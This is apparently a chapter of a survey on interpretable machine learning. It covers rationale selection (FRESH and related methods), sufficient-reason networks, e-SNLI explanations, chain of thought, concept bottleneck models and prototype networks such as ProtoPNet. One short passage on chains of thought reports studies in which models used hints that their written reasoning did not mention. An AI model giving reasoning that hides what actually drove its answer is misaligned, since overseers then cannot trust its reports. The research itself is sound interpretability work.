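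A model can even perform better with a shorter text. In a second experiment, Lei and colleagues searched an Ubuntu operating system forum for similar questions. The model scored 54.6 on a standard measure of search quality when it used about 12% of the words in a question, compared with 53.0 when it used the full question body. It scored 60.0 with the titles users had written. Some of the selected passages were error messages, which rarely appear in titles but are very useful for finding questions about the same problem.

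However, joint training often goes wrong. The selector needs a competent predictor to learn which words matter, and the predictor needs sensible selections to learn the task. Dai and Goebel call this a "chicken and egg" problem. If the selector starts by choosing remarks about price, the predictor may learn to predict aroma ratings from them, which then leads the selector to choose more of them.

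### Training the two networks separately

Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, avoid the problem by not training the two networks together. Their method, FRESH, works as follows:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the full texts.
2. Score the importance of each word for that classifier, for example by its attention weights or gradients.
3. Keep a fixed share of each text, either the highest-scoring words or the highest-scoring continuous passage.
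4. Train a new classifier on these extracts alone, and use it for the predictions.

The scores in the second step may not accurately explain the first classifier's predictions. This doesn't affect the guarantee, because the second classifier makes the final predictions and receives only the extract as input. FRESH can therefore use a post-hoc method that may be unfaithful to build an intrinsic explanation.

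Jain and colleagues compared FRESH with joint training on five datasets, using versions of the language model BERT throughout. The table shows the best variant of each method by F1 score, which combines precision and recall and runs from 0 to 1.

| Task | Average length (words) | Share kept | Full text | Lei and colleagues | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of single sentences | 17 | 20% | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
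| Topic of news items | 30 | 20% | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Results of medical trials | 349 | 10% | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 728 | 30% | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Questions about a passage | 297 | 20% | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.67 |

FRESH's performance drops very little on film reviews but falls nine points on single sentences. When it keeps a fifth of a 17-word sentence, it keeps three or four words, often too few to include both an opinion and the "not" that reverses it. In long reviews, reviewers repeat their verdict, so even a random passage often reveals it. People guessed a film review's sentiment correctly 84% of the time from a random continuous passage as long as FRESH's, and FRESH's own passages raised this only to 92%.

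FRESH's scores also varied much less. On single sentences, they stayed between 0.80 and 0.82 over five runs that differed only in their random starting point, while the scores of joint training ranged from 0.47 to 0.84. The relaxation of Bastings and colleagues, which had beaten the sampled version in their own tests, reached only 0.60 here. Jain and colleagues suspect that BERT performs poorly when a method sets the unselected words to zero, particularly if its lower layers stay fixed, as in these experiments.

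The guarantee covers only what the final classifier received. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that FRESH doesn't show why it chose an extract or how the classifier uses it. The network that scores the words processes the full text, so its choice of words can itself carry information about the answer. Joint training has the same problem.

### Newer selectors

Joint training also does little to push the selector towards the complete rationale once it has found part of it. *Breaking Free from MMI* (2025) gives the example "The food is very delicious, and I like it very much", where either half is enough to predict a good rating. Once the selector has found one half, adding the other barely lowers the error. In the paper's experiment on beer reviews, a trained predictor received mixtures of words that people had marked and random other words. Once marked words made up about 60% of the mixture,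 adding more brought much less improvement.

To fix this, the paper trains the selector on a different signal, the size of the predictor's internal representation of the text. This size grows when the input contains more of what the predictor has learned to use, and it keeps growing after the prediction has stopped improving. With about 15% of the text selected, accuracy on beer aroma rose to 86.9%, from 81.7% with the objective of Lei and colleagues. Overlap with human-marked words, measured as an F1 score in percent, rose from 65.8 to 68.7 for aroma and from 66.5 to 72.7 for appearance.

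A model can predict labels accurately even when its rationales differ widely from those people choose. On reviews of hotel cleanliness, the older model got 97.2% of the labels right with an overlap of only 35.6. Dai and Goebel argue that overlap should not be the main measure. If a model predicts cancer from the name of the hospital in a radiology report, the faithful rationale is the hospital's name, and seeing it helps the reader recognize that the prediction may be unreliable. They judge a selector by how accurately labels can be predicted from the text it selects, at a given length.

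Larger image networks lost much less accuracy when the predictor was given only part of each image. Dai and Goebel cut small photographs of ten kinds of object into 196 patches and gave the predictor about 15% of them. Accuracy fell from 98.4% to 96.4% for the largest of their three networks, from 98.1% to 88.9% for the middle one, and from 96.8% to 79.7% for the smallest. With 20 broader categories, even the largest network fell from 94.7% to 83.0%. The loss was much smaller on film reviews, where BERT's base version scored 91.4% on the whole text and 91.2% on a tenth of it.

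They then use a large model as a teacher for the small ones. The small selector learns to imitate the large one's choice of patches, the small predictor learns to imitate its predictions, and both still learn from the labels. The smallest image network recovered from 79.7% to 93.6%. On film reviews, the two smaller networks did better with a teacher and a tenth of the text than with the full text. That comparison is somewhat unfair to the full-text networks, which learned only from the labels.

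### Highlights that run beside the prediction

Some recent designs give the predictor the whole text and train the network to highlight what it used. In *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training*, Brinner and Zarrieß (2025) object that select-then-predict models usually lose accuracy and give only one highlight even when a text belongs to several classes. Their single network reads the full text and outputs a class together with a separate highlight for each class. During training, the program makes two altered copies of the text, one that keeps the highlighted words and fades the others towards blanks, and one that does the reverse. It runs both through the same network and adjusts the highlights until the first copy yields the right class and the second doesn't. It does not train the classifier on the altered copies.

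On a set of 2,000 film reviews, this network scored 0.975, an ordinary classifier 0.965 and the two-network model of Lei and colleagues 0.930. On scientific abstracts about invasive species, the scores were 0.777, 0.776 and 0.753, in the same order. Brinner and Zarrieß attribute the network's small lead over the ordinary classifier to chance variation between training runs.

Their highlights also agreed better with human highlights than those of the select-then-predict models did. They consider it an advantage that the highlights explain the classification "instead of dictating it", but this means the design fails the computation-path test.

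Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*, use a similar structure but give the highlight an exact meaning. It is meant to be a sufficient reason, a set of features S that is enough to fix the predicted class. The other features can change in three ways:

- The program sets them all to a fixed value, such as a blank for each word.
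- It draws them at random, and the class must stay the same with high probability.
- They may take any values within a stated range, including the worst ones, as in the proofs of Refaeli and colleagues.

The network has one output for the class and another that gives each feature a score from 0 to 1. Features that score at least 0.5 form S. A second pass then runs the network on an input that keeps S and changes the rest. Training minimises

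L = L_pred + λ L_faith + ξ L_card

where L_pred penalises wrong predictions, L_faith penalises a second pass that disagrees with the first, and L_card penalises large sets. For the beer review, the network might predict a low rating and mark "aroma" and "stale". The second pass would then receive those two words and seven blanks, and L_faith would be high if the rating changed.

Bassan and colleagues prove that even approximating the size of the smallest sufficient set is hard for neural networks, so they chose training over post-hoc search. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the post-hoc methods they tested took between two and four and a half minutes per image, while their own network took about a ten-thousandth of a second. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) has since scaled formally guaranteed post-hoc sets to large networks, so the practical argument against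 searching after training is now weaker.

Training encourages sufficiency but does not guarantee it, so Bassan and colleagues measured how often the sets were sufficient. On ImageNet, the average set covered 0.46% of the image, and 81% of the sets were sufficient under attacks that searched for the worst values for the rest of the image. On film reviews, 98% of the sets were sufficient when blanks replaced the other words, but the sets took up 29% of the text. When random words were used instead of blanks, the sets grew to 50% of the text. Random words can introduce a contrary opinion, so the network has to keep longer phrases such as "really hard" and "wandering off the tv".

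| Model and data | Share highlighted | Change in score against an ordinary model | Input to the predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dai and Goebel, film reviews, largest network | 10% | −0.2 points | Highlight only |
| Dai and Goebel, ten kinds of object, largest network | 15% | −2.0 | Highlight only |
| Brinner and Zarrieß, film reviews | A score for every word | +1.0 | Full text |
| Bassan and colleagues, film reviews, blanks | 29% | −0.9 | Full text |
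| Bassan and colleagues, ImageNet | 0.46% | −4.7 | Full image |

The highlights in the last three rows take little to produce, and the experiments suggest that they are often right. But only the restriction in the first two rows guarantees that the predictor could not use any other words or patches. With this restriction, a large network loses 0.2 points on film reviews, so there is little reason to give up the guarantee there. On a hard image task it may lose more than ten points, and a designer has to decide whether the guarantee is worth the loss.

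### Reasons in sentences

A highlight can only repeat parts of the input. To get explanations in ordinary language, *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) added written reasons to an existing dataset of about 570,000 sentence pairs. The task is to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. For instance, "An adult dressed in black holds a stick" contradicts "An adult is walking away, empty-handed". The written reason is that holding a stick implies using one's hands.

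Camburu and colleagues trained models in both orders. In the predict-then-explain version, a network chose the label and then used it to write a one-sentence explanation. Adding explanations barely changed accuracy, which was 83.96% with them and 84.01% without. But when the researchers read the outputs for the first 100 test pairs, they judged only 35% of the explanations correct among those with a correct label.

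In the explain-then-predict version, one network wrote the explanation and another chose the label from that explanation alone. Accuracy fell to 81.7%, but 64% of the explanations were correct. The improvement in explanations came partly from an attention mechanism, and only 50% were correct without it. Besides the order, the selection criteria also changed, since Camburu and colleagues selected the first model for the quality of its labels and the second for the quality of its explanations.

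This second network is a strict version of explain-then-predict. It works like a select-then-predict model, but with a written sentence in place of the selected words, and it has the same loophole. A network given only the human-written explanations could recover the label 97% of the time, often from the wording. People tend to write "X implies Y" for one label and "X does not imply Y" for another, which can reveal the label without giving much of a reason. A correct reason also doesn't always determine the label. "A woman is a person" is an equally good reason for saying that "A woman is in the park" implies "A person is in the park" and that it contradicts "There is no person in the park".

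Camburu and colleagues also found evidence that explanations are harder to guess than labels. The people who wrote the second sentences had left clues to the labels in them. For example, "nobody" and "sleeping" appear mostly in contradictions. A network given only the second sentence of each pair used such clues to get 66 of 100 labels right, but it produced fewer than seven correct explanations.

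Larger language models soon removed the need for a special architecture. *WT5?!* (2020) trained a single text-to-text model to produce both the answer and the explanation. In many cases, its largest version matched people on both. The paper warned that the model might make up a reasonable-sounding explanation. That warning still applies. In *Decodable but Not Faithful*, Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026) trained a code model that wrote fluent explanations of unrelated algorithms.

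A method can also combine formats. Sun extracts post-hoc highlights from a trained classifier, links the highlighted words in a graph and feeds the graph into a second model, which generates the label and the explanation together.

With today's large language models, the prompt can determine whether the explanation comes before or after the answer. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses one prompt for an answer followed by an explanation of one to three sentences, and another for a chain of thought.

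### When the reasons do the work

In experiments by Camburu and colleagues, having a model explain before answering lowered accuracy by about two points. Four years later, in 2022, this had become one of the most effective ways to raise accuracy. Jason Wei and colleagues at Google showed that year that a few worked examples in the prompt were enough to make a large language model write out its steps before answering. With eight such examples, Google's PaLM model solved 57% of school-level word problems, up from 18%, while small models gained little or nothing. The method required no change to the network and no training on explanations.

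The steps help because a language model does a fixed amount of computation for each piece of text it writes. To answer 17 × 24 directly, it has to do the whole multiplication within that limit. If it first writes 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, both results become part of its input, and it only has to add them. Changing 340 to 350 will often change the answer, so these steps pass the computation-path test.

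A short rationale tends to lower accuracy because it takes information away from the predictor. A chain of thought adds computation and still lets the model read the whole question. But that access also means there is less guarantee that the chain of thought reflects what the model used. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) cites several studies in which models used hints that their chains of thought did not mention.

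At first, the chains imitated solutions that people had written, either in the prompt or in the training text. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, let them depart from these examples. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model trained this way to reason before answering. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published its method for a similar model, R1. An experimental version, R1-Zero, wrote several chains for each problem and was rewarded for correct final answers and for keeping to a simple format. During training, its score on a US mathematics competition rose from 16% to 71%, and its chains grew much longer.

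R1-Zero was trained on the same principle that Lei and colleagues used for beer reviews. The program draws some explanations at random, scores the results and makes the successful explanations more likely. In both cases the reasons are weakly supervised. But Lei and colleagues also penalized the model for every word and every break in the rationale, to keep it readable. R1-Zero had no such penalty, and its chains of thought were hard to read and sometimes mixed languages. When DeepSeek added a reward for staying in one language, accuracy fell slightly. Reinforcement learning on final answers makes a chain of thought useful to the model, but whether a person can follow it depends on what else the developers reward.

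### What the formats can express, and what they cost

Highlights show where the evidence is, but not how it leads to the conclusion. In the example of the adult with the stick, a model can highlight "holds a stick" and "empty-handed", but neither sentence includes the fact that holding something occupies a hand. Highlights also can't mark something that is missing, as when a review never mentions the aroma. They explain even less in images, where a highlighted patch on a bird's wing doesn't show whether the colour, the shape or the texture mattered.

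A sufficient reason adds a claim that anyone with access to the model can test, but the set of input features may look odd to a person. One set for a negative film review included words such as "don't" and "off".

Sentences can express the missing link, an absence, or a comparison between two pieces of evidence, but they can also express things that played no part in the computation. A chain of thought can also include intermediate results, such as the 340 above, which a highlight cannot show because they are not in the input.

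Formats that can express more are harder to check. A program can compare two highlights word by word, but there are many good ways to write the same reason. The usual automatic measure counts shared phrases. Camburu and colleagues found that it gave their first model's explanations almost the same score as human explanations compared with each other, although most of the model's explanations were wrong. According to *Formal Proofs as Structured Explanations* (2023), researchers who use the dataset therefore compare 50 to 100 explanations by hand.

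The methods differ just as much in the amount of annotation they require. Select-then-predict models and sufficient-reason networks need only task labels, plus perhaps a thousand annotated texts for comparing their highlights with human ones. Because human highlights for training are expensive, *Deriving Machine Attention from Human Rationales* (2018) used the model of Lei and colleagues to generate highlights automatically.

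Written reasons take the most work to collect. The e-SNLI dataset took 6,325 crowd workers, who first marked the important words and then had to use at least half of them in their explanation. Camburu and colleagues sent 11% of the explanations back for rewriting because they followed an empty template, such as repeating both sentences with "implies" in between. Even then, almost 10% of the explanations were wrong or incomplete, and the share was almost 20% for pairs in which the first sentence implies the second. *NILE* (2020) later dropped every training example whose explanation contained a whole input sentence, which left about 532,000 examples.

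A model can learn to produce chains of thought by reinforcement learning without examples of written reasons, but it needs problems whose answers a program can check. Mathematics and programming have many such problems. For a beer review, a program can check the prediction only against the reviewer's own rating.

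## Deciding through concepts and examples

Some researchers avoid the ambiguity of highlights by restricting what a network can base its decision on. The network still learns how to extract features from pixels or text, but it must decide using units that people can name, such as "red wing", or look at, such as a stored picture of a wing.

Barbiero and colleagues give the most systematic argument for this design. They start from a person who has a vocabulary of concepts and wants to check or correct a model. The model must apply each concept as the person does, so if someone enlarges the apple in a picture, the score for "size" must rise. The concepts must also determine the prediction. If the model classifies an object as an apple because it is small and round, changing the background must not change the prediction unless it changes one of those scores. People can correct such a model as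 well as read it, because changing a concept's score changes everything that depends on it. Rule lists also allow such corrections, but not for photographs, where a radiologist given a highlight can't use it to tell the model that a white spot is not a bone spur.

### Concepts first, then the label

Two groups built models of this kind in 2009, for recognising faces and animals, but ordinary neural networks soon became more accurate. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived the idea with a simple method that can convert almost any network. The designer resizes one layer to one unit per concept and trains each unit to match human annotations of its concept. The first stage of the resulting network, g, predicts the concepts c from the input x. The second, f, predicts the label y from those concepts alone, so the full model is f(g(x)).

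There are two losses, one for errors in the concepts and one for errors in the label, and three ways to combine them:

- Independent training teaches g to predict the concepts and f to predict the label from the true, annotated concepts. The two stages meet only when the model is in use.
- Sequential training teaches g first and then trains f on g's predictions, so f can adapt to g's mistakes.
- Joint training adjusts both stages at once to minimise label loss + λ × concept loss.

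The designer chooses λ. If λ is close to zero, joint training produces an ordinary network whose middle layer has meaningless labels. If λ is very large, joint training approaches sequential training.

### Knees and birds

Koh and colleagues tested the method on two tasks. The first was grading the severity of arthritis from 0 to 3, using 36,369 knee X-rays and ten concepts that radiologists already use for grading, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The second was identifying 200 species of bird in 11,788 photographs, using 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour. The bird annotations were noisy, so they gave every bird of a species the same attributes, based on the majority of labels for that species. For example, if most crows in the data were labelled as having black wings, all crows were given that label.

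| Model | Typical error in X-ray grade | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Ordinary network that also outputs concepts | 0.425 | 16.2% |

On X-rays the bottleneck did not hurt performance, and the sequential model matched the ordinary network with only about a quarter of the data. On birds even the joint model did 2.4 percentage points worse than the ordinary network. The network in the last row serves as a control. It learned from the same annotations but predicted the concepts as a separate output, and it made the fewest mistakes on birds. Some of the benefit of concepts therefore comes from the extra annotations and not from the bottleneck. But this network fails the computation-path test, since editing its concepts does not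 affect its prediction.

Koh and colleagues offer a partial explanation for the X-ray result. In a simplified linear setting with plenty of data, they show that the excess error of an independent bottleneck, divided by that of a standard model, is at most

((k/d) × σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²)

Here k is the number of concepts, d is the number of inputs, and σ_Y² and σ_C² measure the noise in the label and in the concepts. With 10 concepts, 1,000 inputs and nine times as much noise in the label as in the concepts, the ratio is at most (0.09 + 1) / 10, or about 11%. So a few clearly defined concepts can help a lot when the label is uncertain.

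Training a network on the concepts also worked better than extracting them afterwards. A linear model that predicted the bird attributes from an ordinary network's activations was wrong 9% of the time, compared with about 3% for the bottleneck models.

In another experiment, Koh and colleagues pasted birds of each species onto their own type of background for training and shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The ordinary network misclassified 62.7% of the birds and the joint bottleneck 48.2%. Many species share an attribute such as black wings, so it appeared against many backgrounds in training and the bottleneck was less likely to associate it with any one of them. The bottleneck's error rate is still high, and the researchers don't expect every set of concepts to protect against changes in background.

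### Correcting a concept

The following invented model has three concepts and a linear second stage. It predicts severe arthritis if the sum is above zero.

| Concept | Weight | Predicted score | Contribution | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowed joint space | 3 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Bone spurs | 2 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0 |
| Calcification | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Constant | | | −2.5 | −2.5 |
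| **Sum** | | | **0.6** | **−1.2** |

The model predicts severe arthritis. A radiologist sees that the supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image and sets its score to 0. The sum falls to −1.2, and the prediction changes to "not severe". Setting calcification to 0 instead would have given a sum of 0.5 and the same prediction, so the table also shows which scores are worth checking.

In the knee experiment, correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. A program made the corrections, with no radiologist taking part, by replacing the predicted values with existing annotations, which mostly came from a single radiologist. For birds, the program had to correct several groups of attributes before accuracy improved much. Koh and colleagues call the bird results optimistic because they depend on the assumption that experts make no mistakes.

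Corrections did not help the joint bird model, the only bottleneck whose accuracy came close to the ordinary network's. A variant that passed on probabilities instead of raw scores did respond to corrections, but its error before any correction was 22.4%, compared with 19.9% for the original. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) describes the same trade-off between accuracy and ease of correction for joint training in general. With independent training, f learns from true concepts, so it works well when someone supplies them, whereas in joint training it learns from g's outputs. In one joint X-ray model with a very small λ, replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones slightly increased the error.

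The second stage can also receive rounded concept scores. In the example, rounding turns the scores into 0, 1 and 0, and the sum becomes 2 − 2.5 = −0.5, which reverses the prediction without any correction. Rounding prevents leakage, in which the decimals carry information that the concept's name does not cover. However, it generally lowers accuracy.

### When concepts are missing or expensive

The bird data contain about 1.3 million attribute labels, and most tasks have nothing comparable. A list of concepts can also be incomplete. Visual attributes cannot separate two species that differ only in their song. If the species differ only in an attribute that nobody listed, the bottleneck discards the information needed to tell them apart.

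One response is to add a side channel for unnamed features z, so that y = f(c, z). Designers then need fewer annotated concepts, but the prediction depends partly on unnamed features and corrections become unreliable. Suppose a side channel adds 2 to the knee score because it has detected the same apparent spur. The score is then 2.6 before the correction and 0.8 after it, so the model still predicts severe arthritis. Gao and colleagues describe designs that train the side channel to contain no information about the named concepts, which should limit this problem.

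A second response keeps the list of concepts but includes more detail about each one. Concept embedding models, which Mateo Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues introduced in 2022, represent each concept with a vector (a list of numbers) instead of a single score. The network computes one vector for "present" and one for "absent" and mixes them according to the concept's probability. For the bone spurs above, the mix is 90% "present" and 10% "absent". If a radiologist sets the probability to 0, only the "absent" vector remains. These models need as many human labels as before. They are harder to read because the numbers in each vector have no names, and because bone spurs can contribute differently to the predictions for two X-rays even when their probability is the same in both.

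The third response is to let other AI models supply the concepts and the labels. Label-free CBM and LaBo, two methods from 2023, do this for images in roughly the following way:

1. A language model receives the name of each class and lists features that would help to recognise it.
2. A program filters the list. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) drops concepts longer than 30 characters, concepts too similar to a class name, and near-duplicates. For a dataset with 100 classes, this reduced an average of 26 concepts per class to 17.
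3. A vision-language model such as CLIP, which learned from captioned pictures to give matching images and texts similar numerical codes, scores how well each concept fits each image.
4. The bottleneck learns to predict those scores and then to predict the class from them.

This makes the concepts weakly supervised, because people provide only the class labels and names. *Chat-CBM* (2025) also uses a language model for the second stage, to choose a class based on the concepts. It outperformed earlier bottlenecks on bird and animal datasets with human-labelled concepts, but on datasets without such labels it did worse than LaBo when all the training data were available. Its second stage has no short list of weights to inspect, so more of the model is opaque.

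Automatic concepts have readable names, but the names may have little to do with the prediction. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, replaced the concepts with random strings such as "yeoxs", and separately with terms from Roman law. Accuracy on ImageNet100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, stayed above 85%. This can happen because both stages in many of these models are linear. The first multiplies the image features by a matrix W_c, and the second multiplies the result by a matrix W_f. The two matrices combine into one, W_f W_c, so the model can behave like an ordinary linear classifier whatever the concepts are called.

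Tapli and colleagues fix this by adding a non-linear step to the first stage. Using random strings as concepts then lowers accuracy by about 25 points. The model still reaches around 60%, compared with 1% for guessing, so the scores for meaningless strings must carry a lot of information about the image. High accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the concepts are meaningful, even with the fix.

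They also propose checking before training whether a list of concepts suits the images. If it does, each image should match a few concepts strongly and the rest weakly. They measure this with entropy, which for the 100 best-matching concepts would be 4.61 if all matched equally. On ImageNet100, random strings scored 4.57, concepts from Roman law 4.50 and the language model's concepts 3.66. The check was less decisive for birds, since even the human-annotated attributes scored 4.31.

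### Results in 2025 and 2026

With strong image encoders, concept bottlenecks now lose little accuracy on some tasks. On ImageNet100, Tapli and colleagues compared their bottleneck with a linear classifier that used the same encoder directly.

| Encoder | Direct classifier | Best bottleneck | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 91.30% | 90.12% | −1.18 |
| DINOv2 | 92.72% | 92.22% | −0.50 |
| Franca | 94.10% | 93.68% | −0.42 |
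| Perception Encoder | 96.56% | 96.14% | −0.42 |

Part of this result comes from distillation, in which the bottleneck also learns to imitate the direct classifier. Distillation helped much less on Places365, a set of photographs of 365 kinds of scene, where a ResNet bottleneck reached 35.4%, compared with 47.3% for the direct classifier. The best models of Tapli and colleagues reached 86.7% on birds, compared with 81.0% for LaBo, and 92.5% on CIFAR100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, compared with LaBo's 86.8%. On the full ImageNet they reached 81.6%, below LaBo's 84.0%. These comparisons use published figures for the older methods, so they reflect better encoders as well as better bottlenecks.

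Language models tend to propose far more concepts than a task needs. In *AnyBottle*, Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026) name the concepts last instead of first. They start with a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each image patch or word with a few entries from a large dictionary of unnamed patterns. They also train a black-box classifier as a teacher, then build the bottleneck one concept at a time. In each round, a program finds the inputs on which the bottleneck differs most from the teacher, locates the regions that the teacher uses and the bottleneck doesn't, and adds the pattern from those regions that best accounts for the difference. In one run, round 11 added a pattern for toothed chains, which helped classify chainsaws, and round 15 added one for small spheres, which helped classify golf balls.

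The final training repeatedly cuts the list of concepts off at a random point, so the classifier learns to work with only the first few. It can then stop early on easy images. Two concepts were enough to identify a gorilla with 90% confidence, while identifying a polar bear with 95% confidence took 14.

This bottleneck matched or beat its teacher on most of six image datasets and came within two points on the others. On text, it sorted news items by topic with 90.4% accuracy using 94 concepts, matching a linear model that used all 31,477 active patterns. It identified the role of sentences in medical abstracts with 76.0% accuracy using 100 concepts, compared with 73.6% for a linear model that used 25,893 patterns. Both of the bottleneck's text results were within 0.2 points of its teacher's.

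The names are less impressive. In a test on text, one language model described each concept from the documents that activated it most, and a second used the description to predict how strongly other documents would activate it. The predictions' average correlation with the true activations was 0.47 for news and 0.53 for the medical abstracts (1 would be perfect). Stammer and colleagues want people to check the names, which is feasible for a hundred concepts but not for thousands. They also warn that the method copies the teacher's errors. If the teacher relies on an accidental pattern, the bottleneck will include a concept for it.

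According to *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026), most concept bottlenecks for text use a ready-made list of concepts, use a list proposed by a language model, or have a single concept stage near the output. That paper instead places concept layers at several depths of the network.

### Learned concepts with changing weights

An earlier design also dispensed with human concept labels. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, kept the form of a linear model but let neural networks compute both of its parts:

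f(x) = θ₁(x)h₁(x) + θ₂(x)h₂(x) + … + θₖ(x)hₖ(x)

Each hᵢ(x) measures how strongly a learned concept is present, and θᵢ(x) is its weight for this input. To learn useful concepts, the network must reconstruct the input from them while using only a few at a time. People interpret each concept by looking at the training examples that activate it most. In a model for handwritten digits, one concept seemed to stand for the diagonal stroke of a 7.

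Without further restrictions, the weights would explain very little. Take a single input x that serves as its own concept, so that f(x) = θ(x) × x. A network could compute f(x) = x² by setting θ(x) = x. At x = 3 the weight is 3, which suggests that raising x by 0.1 would raise the output by 0.3. The output actually rises from 9 to 9.61, about twice as much, because the weight changes too.

The stability penalty discourages this. It measures the gap between how the output really responds to a small change in the input and how it would respond if the weights stayed fixed:

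penalty = ‖ ∇f(x) − θ(x)ᵀJ(x) ‖

∇f(x) is the true response, and J(x) describes how the concepts change with the input. In the example, the true slope at x = 3 is 6 and the weight is 3, so the penalty is 3. It would be zero if the weight were constant around that point. A model trained with the penalty is roughly linear near each input but can have different weights for very different inputs.

On simple tasks, enforcing stability reduced accuracy only slightly. Accuracy on handwritten digits fell from 99.1% without the penalty to 98.7% with the strongest one tested, and a moderate penalty improved accuracy on some other data. Readable concepts were harder to obtain, and the concepts that help a network predict need not be those that radiologists use. When Koh and colleagues looked for the ten knee concepts inside a self-explaining network, they recovered them no better than from an ordinary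 network. The typical error was 0.68 in both cases, compared with 0.53 for a bottleneck trained on those concepts.

### This looks like that

Some visual features are easier to show than to name. *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (Poché, Hervier and Bakkay, 2023) cites psychological research finding that people routinely use examples to understand and explain things. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduces ProtoPNet, a network that classifies images by comparing their parts with parts of training images.

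An ordinary image network first turns a photograph into a grid of 7 by 7 patches, each described by a few hundred numbers. ProtoPNet also stores ten prototypes per class, and each prototype is a description of one patch. For each prototype, the network finds the most similar patch in the new image and computes

similarity = log( (d² + 1) / (d² + ε) )

where d is the distance between the two descriptions and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If ε is 0.0001, a squared distance of 1 gives a similarity of 0.7, a squared distance of 0.01 gives 4.6, and a perfect match gives 9.2. The network multiplies the similarities by weights and adds them up for each class. For one photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, the head scored 6.5 against a stored woodpecker head and the wing 4.4 against a stored wing. With weights of 1, these two matches add 10.9 to the score for that species.

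Training has three steps:

1. The network learns its patch descriptions and prototypes together. Besides penalising wrong answers, the loss pulls each image towards a prototype of its own class and pushes it away from those of other classes.
2. A program replaces each prototype with the description of the nearest patch from a training image of the same class.
3. The program adjusts the final weights and pushes those that link a prototype to other classes towards zero, so that the model relies less on arguments such as "it is a woodpecker because it doesn't look like a sparrow".

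The second step makes the explanation intrinsic. Before it, a prototype is a list of numbers that any picture could only approximate. Afterwards, the network compares the new image with a patch from a real photograph. Replacing the prototypes could change predictions, but Chen and colleagues prove that a correct prediction won't change if the prototypes move very little and the winning class has a large enough lead. With ten prototypes per class, that lead must be at least 14 points. A close match adds about 6.5 points, so the theorem covers only very clear cases.

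ProtoPNet needs only the species label of each bird, not annotations of heads or wings. On cropped bird photographs, its accuracy ranged from 3.5 points below the same network without prototypes to 2.9 points above. Adding the scores of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8%, on par with some of the best networks of the time, but tripled the number of prototypes to 6,000.

A pair of matching patches is still ambiguous in some of the ways a highlight is. Poché and colleagues point out that if two objects are both red and round, a person may attribute their similarity to the colour when the model used the shape. *This Looks Like That, Because ...* (2020) therefore adds a separate explanation to each prototype. Prototypes can also mislead because patches with similar representations inside a network may not look similar to people.

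Later designs changed most parts of ProtoPNet. *ProtoMask* (2025) lists several that let classes share prototypes. Sharing allows a prototype to represent a more general feature, but it can also make the prototype more complex. In PIP-Net, one of these designs, some prototypes match patches that show quite different things. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) splits these prototypes into separate concepts.

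A recent successor, *Part-Set Prototypes for Explainable Mountain Gazelles Sex Classification* (2026), determines the sex of mountain gazelles from photographs. Each prototype is a set of several patch descriptions with no fixed arrangement, so it can follow a curved horn or cover areas that don't touch. All classes share the same prototypes. The method leaves its image encoder, DINOv3, unchanged because adapting it to a small wildlife dataset could lead to overfitting.

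### Local scores, global weights

Concept bottlenecks and prototype networks combine local and global explanations. *Beyond L₂* (2026) writes the final step of a prototype network as choosing the class with the highest value in Wᵀa. The similarities a vary from image to image, while the weights W stay the same. In the knee example, the score of 0.9 for bone spurs is local and the weight of 2 is global. Their product, 1.8, is the contribution of bone spurs to this one prediction.

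The ten woodpecker prototypes and their weights explain how the model recognises one species. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (Wan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) calls such explanations of a single class semi-local.

The global part becomes harder to read as it grows. A linear second stage for the bird attributes has 112 × 200 = 22,400 weights. ProtoPNet has 2,000 prototypes and thus 400,000 weights, but its third training step leaves mainly the 2,000 that link each prototype to its own class. Self-explaining networks have no fixed weights. For the knee X-rays, Koh and colleagues used a small neural network as the second stage. When they replaced it with a linear one, the model was about as accurate but benefited less from corrections, and they could not explain why.

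Fixed weights let people find some errors before anyone uses the model, as with the asthma curve. For example, a radiologist would object to a negative weight for bone spurs. But the weights don't show how the first stage computes its scores. If it detected bone spurs partly from a hospital's label in the corner of the X-ray, the weights would still look sensible, and the error would show up only in individual patients' scores.

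## Teaching models with explanations

If a network detects bone spurs partly from the hospital's label in the corner of an X-ray, a radiologist who notices this can do little about it unless the training procedure can use that feedback. Under the fourth view of built-in explanations, models are trained on explanations so that they can learn from such feedback, even if the finished model doesn't display any explanations.

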